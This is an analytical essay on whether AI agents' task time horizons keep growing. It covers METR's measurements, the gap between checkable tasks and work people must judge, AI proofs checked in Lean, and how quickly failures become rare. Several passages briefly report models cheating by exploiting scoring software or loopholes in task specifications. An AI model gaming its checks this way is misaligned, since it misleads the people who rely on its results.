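To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few were left to show where its success rate dropped below half. As a result, the margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66. According to Lee, METR staff warned against treating the latest results as definitive.

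The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 also makes the apparent pace of improvement uncertain. If we treat o1's 40 minutes as exact, the central estimate for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling every 3.4 months since o1. An estimate of 5 hours would imply a doubling every 4.8 months, or about 6-fold growth a year, while 66 hours would imply a doubling every 2.1 months, or about 50-fold growth a year. METR fits its trend to many models, which reduces the effect of any one of them, but Lee is right that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

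*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contains an extreme example of the same problem. It concerns a different set of tasks, on which Astra had to give short answers without writing out a chain of thought. The first estimate was 150 minutes, but the set had few long tasks. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail all of them reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes, roughly an eighth of the original.

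Having few hard tasks also makes the results more sensitive to choices in the analysis. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a mistake in METR's use of regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. The error is small compared with the confidence intervals, and it hardly affects a trend in which horizons double several times a year.

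Cheating can matter more. Suppose a model makes many attempts at eight-hour tasks, completes 40% of them without cheating, gets a passing score on 20% by exploiting the scoring software, and fails the rest. With *b* = 1 in the formula above, its horizon is 5.3 hours if the exploits count as failures, 12 hours if they count as successes, and 8 hours if they are left out. None of these figures is simply correct. Counting an exploit as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task properly, while leaving it out assumes the model would have done as well on those attempts as on the others.

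Faulty tests can make a model look weaker than it is by rejecting correct solutions, or stronger by accepting incomplete ones. The wrong answer keys in tau-bench show that such errors can affect a large part of a widely used benchmark. They are especially a problem when scores are close to the maximum, because the few remaining failures may come from faulty tasks rather than the model's mistakes.

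### Whether an hour is a good unit of difficulty

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. For tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, difficulty for AI hardly changed with length. Outside that range, it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

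This mainly affects the older part of the trend. The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 took 21 months and fell mostly within the easy range. The rise from o1 to Opus 4.6 was larger, took only 14 months, and lay entirely above that range. If Fithian is right, the chart overstates earlier progress relative to recent progress. His result also makes it riskier to extend the line, because there could be other easy or difficult stretches among tasks of hundreds of hours, and nobody has the data to check.

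Witkin doubts the human times because METR drew them from what he calls an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers. METR agrees that its times are probably too long in one respect, because its testers start each task unfamiliar with the project, like new hires, and someone who already knew it would be quicker.

An error of this kind affects the horizons more than their growth. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon should also be half as long, and the doubling time stays the same. The trend changes only if the error varies with the length of the task. It may well, because METR's averages leave out people who failed, and people presumably fail long tasks more often. If those people would have needed more time than the ones who finished, the longest tasks take longer than recorded, and the newest models' horizons are underestimated. For tasks whose length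 was estimated rather than timed, the error could be in either direction.

### How much of the first premise survives

Measured performance has risen fast. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5 hours, the bottom of its range, it was 75 times GPT-4's from less than three years earlier. No plausible correction to the human times or the curve would cancel an increase that large. Performance has also grown rapidly on OpenAI's research tasks, which are outside METR's collection.

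The rise has also been fairly steady, most clearly in the Epoch index. An acceleration is less certain. The evidence favours one in programming and mathematics since 2024, but estimates of its size depend on a few recent models that METR can't measure precisely. The estimate of a working week for Astra is best treated as a rough magnitude, and the doubling time of 3.6 months as one reasonable estimate among several.

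However, nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks that are long or difficult for people but whose results software can score, so the word "hard" in the premise needs a narrower meaning.

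## Hard problems with checkable answers and hard problems without them

The second premise of the trend argument is that the measurements represent the hard problems people want solved. Most of the measurements use checkable tasks, whose results can be graded quickly and with little effort by a fixed procedure, such as a proof checker or a software test. A proof is checkable no matter how hard it was to find. The effects of a hospital's ten-year plan take years to appear, and people may still disagree afterwards about whether the plan was good, so it isn't checkable in this sense. Many tasks are only partly checkable. For example, tests can show that a program gives the right outputs, but not that the next programmer will understand it.

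### Why training and testing favour the same tasks

One common reinforcement learning method has the model attempt the same problem many times and compares each attempt's score with the average. Suppose a program scores each passing attempt 1 and each failing attempt 0, and 4 of 16 attempts pass. The average is 0.25, so training makes each passing attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each failing attempt less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

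This takes a great many graded attempts. A computer can grade a million programs or proofs quickly, but an expert who spent half an hour on each would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work.

Developers can train a second model to imitate human graders, but its mistakes matter more as problems get harder. Suppose the second model accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model being trained is right half the time, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right only 1% of the time, 83% are wrong, and training mostly rewards wrong answers. A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong answer, so it stays useful even when right answers are very rare. This helps explain why, as Newsroom America reports, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics.

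The effort of grading affects benchmarks too. METR makes about 1,000 runs to test one model, and grading them by hand would be a lot of work. Witkin quotes METR on how its original tasks differ from real ones. Automatic scoring restricts the format of solutions, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. None of the tasks involves other autonomous agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Lee points out that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals may change during a project, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

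Developers can therefore train models most effectively on the tasks that evaluators find easiest to score, so benchmark scores would rise quickly even if models got no better at anything else. Models may well have improved at other tasks too, since skill at programming could carry over to planning a project, but benchmarks with checkable answers can't show whether it does.

### Mathematics in 2026

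The strongest evidence that models can solve very hard problems comes from mathematics. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By Epoch's count, AI systems solved two of them on a fixed budget and five across all attempts. These scores are low, but each solved problem had been open until then.

OpenAI claims a much bigger result in *the work now within reach*. It says one of its internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether solutions to the standard equations of fluid flow always stay smooth and finite. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) presented 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model.

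According to the Romanian news site HotNews.ro, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced in November that an unreleased version of Claude had helped him prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers.

How much outsiders can trust these results depends largely on Lean, a proof assistant. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The Riemann proof is written in Lean. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 24 years of full-time work to read the first version and five weeks to read the second.

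Nobody has to read the whole proof to confirm that the theorem is true. Other mathematicians can run the kernel, then check that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof adds no axioms. The kernel could still have bugs, and Kruer mentions in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that bugs have let language models get bogus proofs past it before.

As of late November 2026, the four sets of results have different standing:

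- **Erdős set:** Epoch AI, which did not build the models, counts the successes.
- **Navier–Stokes:** The solution is OpenAI's own claim. Kruer, who is sceptical of language models, does not dispute it.
- **The 722 manuscripts:** Many have Lean proofs. The Next Web reports OpenAI's warning that the others could contain errors.
- **Riemann hypothesis:** Anthropic has a Lean proof. Zvi treats the theorem as proved, while HotNews.ro reports the announcement without mentioning any outside check.

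The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each for solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules require publication and then a wait of at least two years for mathematicians to accept the result, so neither solution can qualify yet.

If the proofs hold up, it will be hard to maintain that language models only repeat what people already know. The proofs are much weaker evidence of reliability, because a model can fail many times and still prove a theorem by succeeding once. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt has a 95% chance of producing at least one proof in 3,000 attempts, and Lean can identify it. If the same model suggested 3,000 business strategies with the same odds, about three would be good, but there would be no quick way to find them.

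A count of successes also leaves out the problems a model failed to solve. To turn 722 manuscripts into a success rate, one would also need to know how many problems the model attempted. The Erdős results are more informative in this respect because the set of problems has a fixed size.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks other fields could follow mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company had been giving its models open problems for over a year when an upgraded model began to answer long-standing questions one after another. Pachocki suggests that research on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind language models, could see a similar burst as soon as 2027.

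That is plausible for some of this research. A better way to train a model on text should lower its prediction error on text it has not seen, and a program can measure that. But checking a new training method may take a large training run, which uses far more computing power than checking a proof, so a model could make far fewer attempts.

### Work that people have to judge

Kinniment and colleagues' November update for METR included tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also had to score philosophical arguments, which Newsroom America reports they did less well than people.

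Models have improved even here. A year earlier, METR had rated models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". If a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth using, the newer rating is consistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful. But two verbal ratings a year apart are too little to estimate a growth rate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

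Evaluators can partly check a model's judgement by collecting human ratings in advance. When METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 in September, one of its five tasks used a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had already rated. A program can compare a model's scores with such ratings with almost no further work. However, the result measures agreement with the raters, so a model with better judgement than theirs would score lower where it disagreed with them.

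Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors, who knew the work best, rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same.

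The agents succeeded at writing and running the code, which is easier to test, but failed to produce research that an expert would accept. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and authors may prefer their own approach to a question.

OpenAI's staff describe a similar division of labour. iXBT reports that they credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some pretraining researchers, however, developed ideas jointly with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ones. Staff also think they are still better than the models at choosing promising research directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, though one pretraining researcher was not at all sure this would last.

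### Agents at work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's internal figures cover tasks that its researchers wanted done. The overall rise in unassisted success since March is an average over very different kinds of work. The table gives figures for particular kinds of work, taken from OpenAI, iXBT and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The broad categories of communication, analysis and infrastructure may overlap with the narrower tasks.

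| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

In the table, agents do worst on code that runs finished models, even though it should be fairly easy to check, since engineers can test its output and measure its speed. They do well on communication, which is harder to grade. Checkability alone therefore doesn't explain the results, and the size and complexity of the task probably matter more here. An agent that monitors a training run has to notice when something goes wrong, while an agent writing new code has to make it fit into a large system that other people built.

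How OpenAI judges success may also affect the ranking. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether tasks had succeeded, and a classifier may detect broken code more easily than a misleading summary. TechRadar mentions that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

The September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. These were probably among the hardest to check, so data from real work may lean towards checkable tasks as well. In more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that analysis, a person had intervened at least once.

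### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. He estimates from company data that agents complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. For current models, he calculates that METR's chart would suggest roughly nine hours and six hours, respectively, which is 33 and 41 times as long. This calculation uses a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch index.

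Part of the gap may arise because METR and the companies measure human time differently. METR's human testers are new to each project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' figures count the time such an expert would need, applying the full tenfold correction would still leave gaps of about threefold and fourfold.

ErnestScribbler's (2026) *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* suggests a smaller correction. It found that if METR's human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing Naam's gaps by 2.3 leaves about 14 and 18. Accounting for failed human attempts raised METR's horizons by 28% to 47%, which would widen the gaps.

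Ambiguous and impossible tasks could explain more of the difference, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours on clear, feasible tasks, and its success falls with task length as in METR's formula with *b* = 1. Its 80% horizon on those tasks is two hours. Now suppose that staff also give it some tasks of every length that it cannot complete:

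| Share of tasks it cannot complete | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| 10% | 1 hour | 6.4 hours |
| 15% | 30 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 19% | 6 minutes | 5 hours |
| 20% | none | 4.8 hours |

Naam has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for such tasks and for faulty tools, and he says the remaining uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions much. The size of this adjustment matters, as in the example. If the true share were 19% and he had assumed 15%, his estimate could be several times too low or too high, depending on how he made the correction.

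Whether to make the correction at all is also debatable. Leaving out tasks that nobody could do makes sense when measuring a model's ability. But a manager deciding what to delegate should keep the ambiguous ones, because many requests at work are vague and a good employee would ask what was meant.

Naam also infers from the slow rise of OpenAI's 80% horizon that the gap is growing. Changes in what staff delegate could have caused the slow rise. According to OpenAI's September report, researchers were increasingly handing over high-level and longer tasks. If the agent in the table doubled its 50% horizon on clear tasks to 16 hours, while the share of tasks it could not complete rose from 10% to 15%, its overall 80% horizon would stay at one hour. Researchers may also have learned which jobs suit an agent, which would have made the 80% horizon rise faster. Success rates alone cannot separate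 these two effects.

OpenAI's success rates weakly support Naam's view that the 80% horizon is short and has grown slowly, even though agents' success rates on longer tasks have risen rapidly. The rough curves through those rates in the previous section put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and only 16 minutes in October. This evidence is weak because the curves extrapolate from two-hour tasks to much shorter ones.

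Optimists can reply that a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. By Naam's own rule of thumb, five doublings equal 25 points on the Epoch index, or less than two years of progress at 14 points a year. Progress on real work would then follow progress on the benchmarks after a delay. This reply holds only if the gap stops growing, and OpenAI's data cover too few months to show whether it will.

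Agents with short horizons can still be useful. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that AI has accelerated research at Anthropic largely by assisting human researchers.

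Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that the pace of improvement had nearly doubled. The staff's estimates came from informal polls and may be too high. Even if they are right, research as a whole can speed up by less than 12 times, because the steps that agents cannot do take up a growing share of the time.

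So the second premise is partly true. Models have improved quickly on real work as well as on benchmarks, at least when a 50% success rate is good enough. But a benchmark horizon overstates the length of task that someone can delegate and expect to be completed, by a factor that could be anywhere from about 3 to more than 40.

### The cost of an exact specification

One way to close the gap would be to write down exactly what counts as success, so that more work can be checked. Kruer argues that this is usually impractical. He thinks developers know how to teach a model almost any specific task that has a clear measure of performance, but that small changes to the task lead the model to fail or to exploit loopholes in the definition of success. Closing those loopholes takes someone who knows the field and can also write exact specifications, and in most fields very few people can do both.

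The specification may then take more work than doing the job from an informal description. Kruer gives the example of chip design, where he says a typical processor project anecdotally has about three specification and validation engineers for every design engineer, and five to one is not unheard of. If all these engineers are paid the same, a model that did all the design work would save only a quarter of the labour cost at three to one, and a sixth at five to one.

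Mathematics avoids most of this effort, which is why Kruer was not persuaded by the Navier–Stokes result. The theorem is already an exact specification, mathematicians have examined it for decades, and Lean's library contains well-tested versions of the objects in the theorem. In other fields, people often discover what they want only while doing the work, so they have to keep revising the specification.

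The main alternative is to have people review what the model produces. The reviewers' time then limits output, and they can miss serious problems. Kruer mentions the xz backdoor, malicious code that an attacker hid in a widely used compression program.

He concludes that only three kinds of company can use fully autonomous models: those that can tolerate failures, those with narrow tasks and clear guardrails, and those that already pay for rigorous specification, such as chip designers and drug developers.

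Kruer probably exaggerates how fragile models are. When the Princeton group reworded questions, GPT-5.5 kept 91% of its normal accuracy, which is a real loss but far from failure. But rewording a question is a milder change than altering the task, so this is evidence against only part of his claim.

A specification can also be worth its cost if people reuse it often enough. Suppose writing one costs three times as much as paying a person to do the job once, and running the model costs almost nothing. The specification loses money on a single job, but over ten jobs it costs 30% of the human labour it replaces. Reuse helps with payroll or routine tests, but much less with a research project or a legal dispute, where each case needs a new definition of success.

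The most serious reply to Kruer is that models may learn to write the specifications themselves, or to judge work without one. A person could then correct a model's draft specification, which is often quicker than writing one from scratch. METR's ratings of evaluation designs have improved, which is some evidence that models can learn this, since designing an evaluation means deciding what should count as success.

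Results so far are mixed, however. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of the tasks that involved building environments to train and test models, a skill close to the one this reply requires. People also find this work difficult. HotNews.ro reports that Anthropic discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview in February after researchers noticed unwanted behaviour. A later internal review flagged problems in more than 10% of the model's active training environments, including faulty task setups and opportunities to cheat.

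Training a model to judge work runs into the same difficulty, because the model needs examples of good judgement to learn from. Developers can average many experts' ratings to reduce individual errors, but a mistake that most of the experts share would remain in the training data. Where results eventually become clear, as in drug trials, developers could use those results instead, but they might have to wait years for each one.

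## From succeeding half the time to almost never failing

METR's latest horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, which means the model fails half the time on tasks of that length. Few people would hand over a week's work to a model that fails that often. They would want to know how much shorter a task has to be before failure becomes rare, or how long they must wait until failure is rare on week-long tasks. According to premise 3 of the trend argument, rising average success will make failure rare. Whether that happens depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

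### How small errors add up

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued in talks since 2023 that language models are bound to go wrong on long outputs. He assumes that each token has a small chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and that nothing that follows can bring it back. An answer of *n* tokens then stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. The same calculation applies to an agent's steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time (0.99^100), and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

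The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't determine how large *e* is. On LeCun's assumptions, a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens and gets the answer right half the time has an *e* of about 1 in 14,000. Small improvements also make much longer tasks feasible. Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a benchmark of single steps, but it increases the number of steps the agent has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693.

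Sinha, Arun and colleagues point out this effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) and also tested whether the error rate stays constant during a long run. They gave models a plan and all the necessary facts, so that errors could come only from execution. At each turn the model looked up numbers in a list and added them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on a single turn.

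However, accuracy per turn fell as the run went on, partly because models made more errors when the history contained their own wrong totals. Using larger models did not fix this, but letting models reason before each answer largely did. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in one go. So LeCun's formula is too optimistic for models that answer without reasoning first, because it treats the error rate as fixed. The experiment tested only simple sums, though, and a model that can keep a correct running total may still lose track of a legal argument.

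### A half-life for agents

Nobody knows how many steps there are in one of METR's tasks. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore counted minutes of human working time instead. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute's work for a person. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms have one too, and their number halves over every half-life. For an agent, the half-life is the 50% time horizon, *T*₅₀, and the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

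*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The horizon for another success rate *p* is the value of *t* at which *S*(*t*) = *p*, which is *t* = *T*₅₀ × log₂(1/*p*). The 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times as long, and the 99.9% horizon is 0.0014 times as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours could therefore do 13-hour tasks with 80% success, 35-minute tasks with 99% success, and 3.5-minute tasks with 99.9% success.

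The 50% horizon is 693 times the 99.9% horizon, so the 99.9% horizon has to double about 9.4 times to reach the current 50% horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that takes 34 months. Reaching the same task length at 99% reliability takes 22 months, and each additional nine (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) adds about a year. Ord used METR's original doubling time of seven months and got about four years for 99% and six for 99.9%.

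If this is right, premise 3 is nearly true as long as premise 4 holds, because models would almost never fail at a task about three years after they could do it half the time. Ord's evidence was that his formula, which has one adjustable number, fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own S-shaped curve, which has two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR had measured an 80% horizon about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. Ord's formula gives about a third, within the margin of error.

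### What METR measured at 80%

The fit is worse for later models. The table gives METR's estimates at both success rates. The estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord's paper, and those for o3 and GPT-5 come from a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The 80% figure for Mythos comes from Naam. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the table uses METR's original estimates, from before its March 2026 correction.

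| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | | | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 13.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or more | 4 hours | 4 or more |

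All the ratios are above 3.1, and those for the two Opus models are far above it. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, for example, the 50% horizon more than doubled, but the 80% horizon, which matters to anyone who needs four successes in five, rose by only two minutes.

The exact ratios are uncertain. METR's range for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR has also said that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, and that it could not rule out anything from no increase to 50%. If Opus 4.5's 80% horizon were 50% longer, its ratio would still be 7. It is harder to say whether the gap has been growing. It widened with each model in the table from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, but may have narrowed with Mythos, whose 50% horizon METR could not measure properly. The 80% horizon rose nearly tenfold between GPT-5 and Mythos, in well under a year. That is good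 evidence for the optimists, because the gains were not confined to tasks the model gets right half the time.

A high ratio means that success falls slowly as tasks get longer. For a given 50% horizon, this means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. If Opus 4.5 had a constant hazard, it would complete 94% of 27-minute tasks. It completed 80%, so it failed about three times as often as a constant hazard implies. On tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, a constant hazard gives a success rate of 6%, while METR's curve, fitted through the two horizons, gives 31%.

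OpenAI's records of real work follow a similar pattern. In October, its agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. If doubling a task's length squared the chance of success, they would have completed 21% of tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%.

### The shape of the curve matters more than the horizon

Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one number, *k*, to the half-life formula:

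*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*)

This is the Weibull distribution. When *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as the old one. When *k* is below 1, the curve is flatter. A formula with an extra number always fits at least as well, so a better fit proves little by itself, but Ord was persuaded because Hamilton found *k* significantly below 1 for every model. The values clustered around 0.6 and hardly changed as models improved. For people, *k* was about 0.37.

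The next table shows how much this matters for rare failure by applying four curves to a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Two of the curves are METR's, whose steepness *b* would be about 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.58 for Opus 4.5. The last column gives the wait until the agent completes 99.9% of 40-hour tasks, if the curve's shape stays the same and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Wait for 99.9% at 40 hours |
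|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 13 hours | 35 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 34 months |
| METR's curve, *b* = 1 | 10 hours | 24 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 36 months |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes | 3 seconds | 57 months |
| METR's curve, *b* = 0.58 | 3.7 hours | 56 seconds | 1 second | 61 months |

All four agents have the same headline result, but their 80% horizons differ by a factor of about 3.5 and their 99.9% horizons by a factor of about 200. A horizon of one second results from extending a curve fitted mostly to tasks of minutes and hours to a 99.9% success rate. It is not a serious estimate, since nobody delegates one-second tasks.

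The wait varies less, because exponential growth closes even large gaps in a few years. It ranges from just under three years to just over five, or from five and a half to ten if the doubling time is seven months. Agents also start from a shorter horizon on real work. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI have an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. If so, their 99% horizon would be 43 seconds under a constant hazard, and even shorter under a flatter curve.

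Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. That is a reasonable way to choose between two curves that fit about equally well, but it doesn't measure the 99% horizon.

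### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

Ord reads the flatter curve as a sign that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same shape.

Suppose that, at every task length, half the tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, and that its half-life is 16 hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones. On either kind alone, the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon. On the two together, the 50% horizon is about three hours and the 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. The combined curve is flatter even though the hazard stays constant during each task. When tasks are several hours long, the agent fails nearly all the hard ones, so most of its successes come from easy ones.

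The difference matters to someone who needs failures to be rare. In this example, the agent succeeds 99% of the time on easy tasks that take 14 minutes, but reaches that rate on hard tasks only if they take less than a minute. A user who learned to tell easy tasks from hard ones could delegate much more than the combined curve suggests. If the hazard really fell during each task, sorting tasks this way would not help, but the user could trust the agent more once it had got through the difficult opening.

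Repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations, as they separated the steady agent from the erratic one. By Fithian's count, which Zhao cites, the agent always succeeded or always failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and all tasks of a given length had the same chance of success. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be no shorter for a perfectly steady agent, and four times shorter for an erratic agent with a constant hazard.

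Much of agents' failure therefore depends on the task. This gives premise 3 some support, since people can keep doing the tasks that an agent always fails, but it also means that retrying will fix fewer failures.

Zhao then estimated whether the hazard rises or falls within tasks, and found no clear fall for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rise. This could mean that errors compound, or only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. In the newer data, the results at first pointed to a rise for nine of the ten leading models, but for none of them when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing. This restriction is substantial, since Fithian reports that 29% of METR's tasks have no valid human timing. The analysis also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which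 METR's data cannot confirm. Zhao's results therefore don't refute Ord's falling hazard, but it remains unproven.

### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. The results would also depend much more on the method and on any broken tasks.

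If an agent solved all 228 tasks in METR's collection, and the tasks were independent, a tester could be 95% confident only that its failure rate was below 1.3%. The tasks are not independent, because they fall into 79 families of similar tasks. Faulty tests could also lower the score of a flawless agent. If three tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions, the agent would score 98.7%, and if the faults affected tasks of every length equally, it would have no 99% horizon.

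A single odd failure can have a similar effect. Suppose the collection has 20 tasks of about a minute each, and the agent fails one of them because it misreads the format of the answer. Its success rate at that length is then 95%, which bends the fitted curve towards that point. When the success rate is around 50%, one failure more or less in 20 hardly matters.

METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because those at 50% and 80% have done so, doubling every 212 and 213 days in its original data. This is fair evidence that the trend holds at 90%, and perhaps 95%, but much weaker evidence that it holds at 99.9%. At an 80% success rate, a fifth of attempts fail, mostly for reasons that better models can remove. When only a few attempts in a thousand fail, a larger share of the failures may come from vague requests, tools that stop working or records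 that were already wrong. If such causes spoil 1% of attempts and better models can't remove them, the success rate can't exceed 99%, however long the 50% horizon becomes.

An agent could sometimes avoid these failures by asking what a vague request means or noticing that a record looks wrong. But this takes a different skill from the one METR's well-specified tasks measure, and the trend on those tasks doesn't show how quickly that skill will improve.

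### Noticing and repairing errors

LeCun's calculation assumes that an error is final. In practice, agents often notice and fix their errors. If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error. It then completes a 100-step task 90% of the time instead of 37%, the same improvement it would get from making a tenth as many errors without repairing any.

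A model can correct an error only if there is some sign of it and some way to undo it, so error correction will help most on the checkable tasks where models already do best.

Even if agents get better at fixing their own errors, that is no reason to expect more of them than METR's time horizons suggest. METR scores the finished task, so its results already include the benefit of any fixes the agent made along the way. Ord even takes the good fit of his original formula, which assumes no recovery from errors, as a hint that agents were poor at recovering.

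Ord suggests that people may correct earlier failures better than AI agents do. In METR's data, human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord says a constant hazard would give 6.25% at 12 hours. But 12 hours is eight half-lives, which leaves only 0.4%, so the human advantage on his own formula is much larger than he states. He also points out that a mixture of strong and weak testers would make success rates fall more slowly, as a mixture of easy and hard tasks would, so the comparison doesn't prove that people recover better.

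### Putting repeated attempts to a vote

Another way to reduce errors is to run each step several times and take the majority answer. If three attempts are independent and each is right 99% of the time, at least two are wrong in about 0.03% of steps. A 100-step task then succeeds 97% of the time, but uses three times as much computation.

The improvement depends on the attempts making different mistakes. Copies of one model have the same training and instructions, so they may well make the same ones. If a tenth of the errors occur on steps that every copy gets wrong, success over 100 steps drops from 97% to 88%. If half do, it drops to 60%, and adding more votes cannot raise it above 61%.

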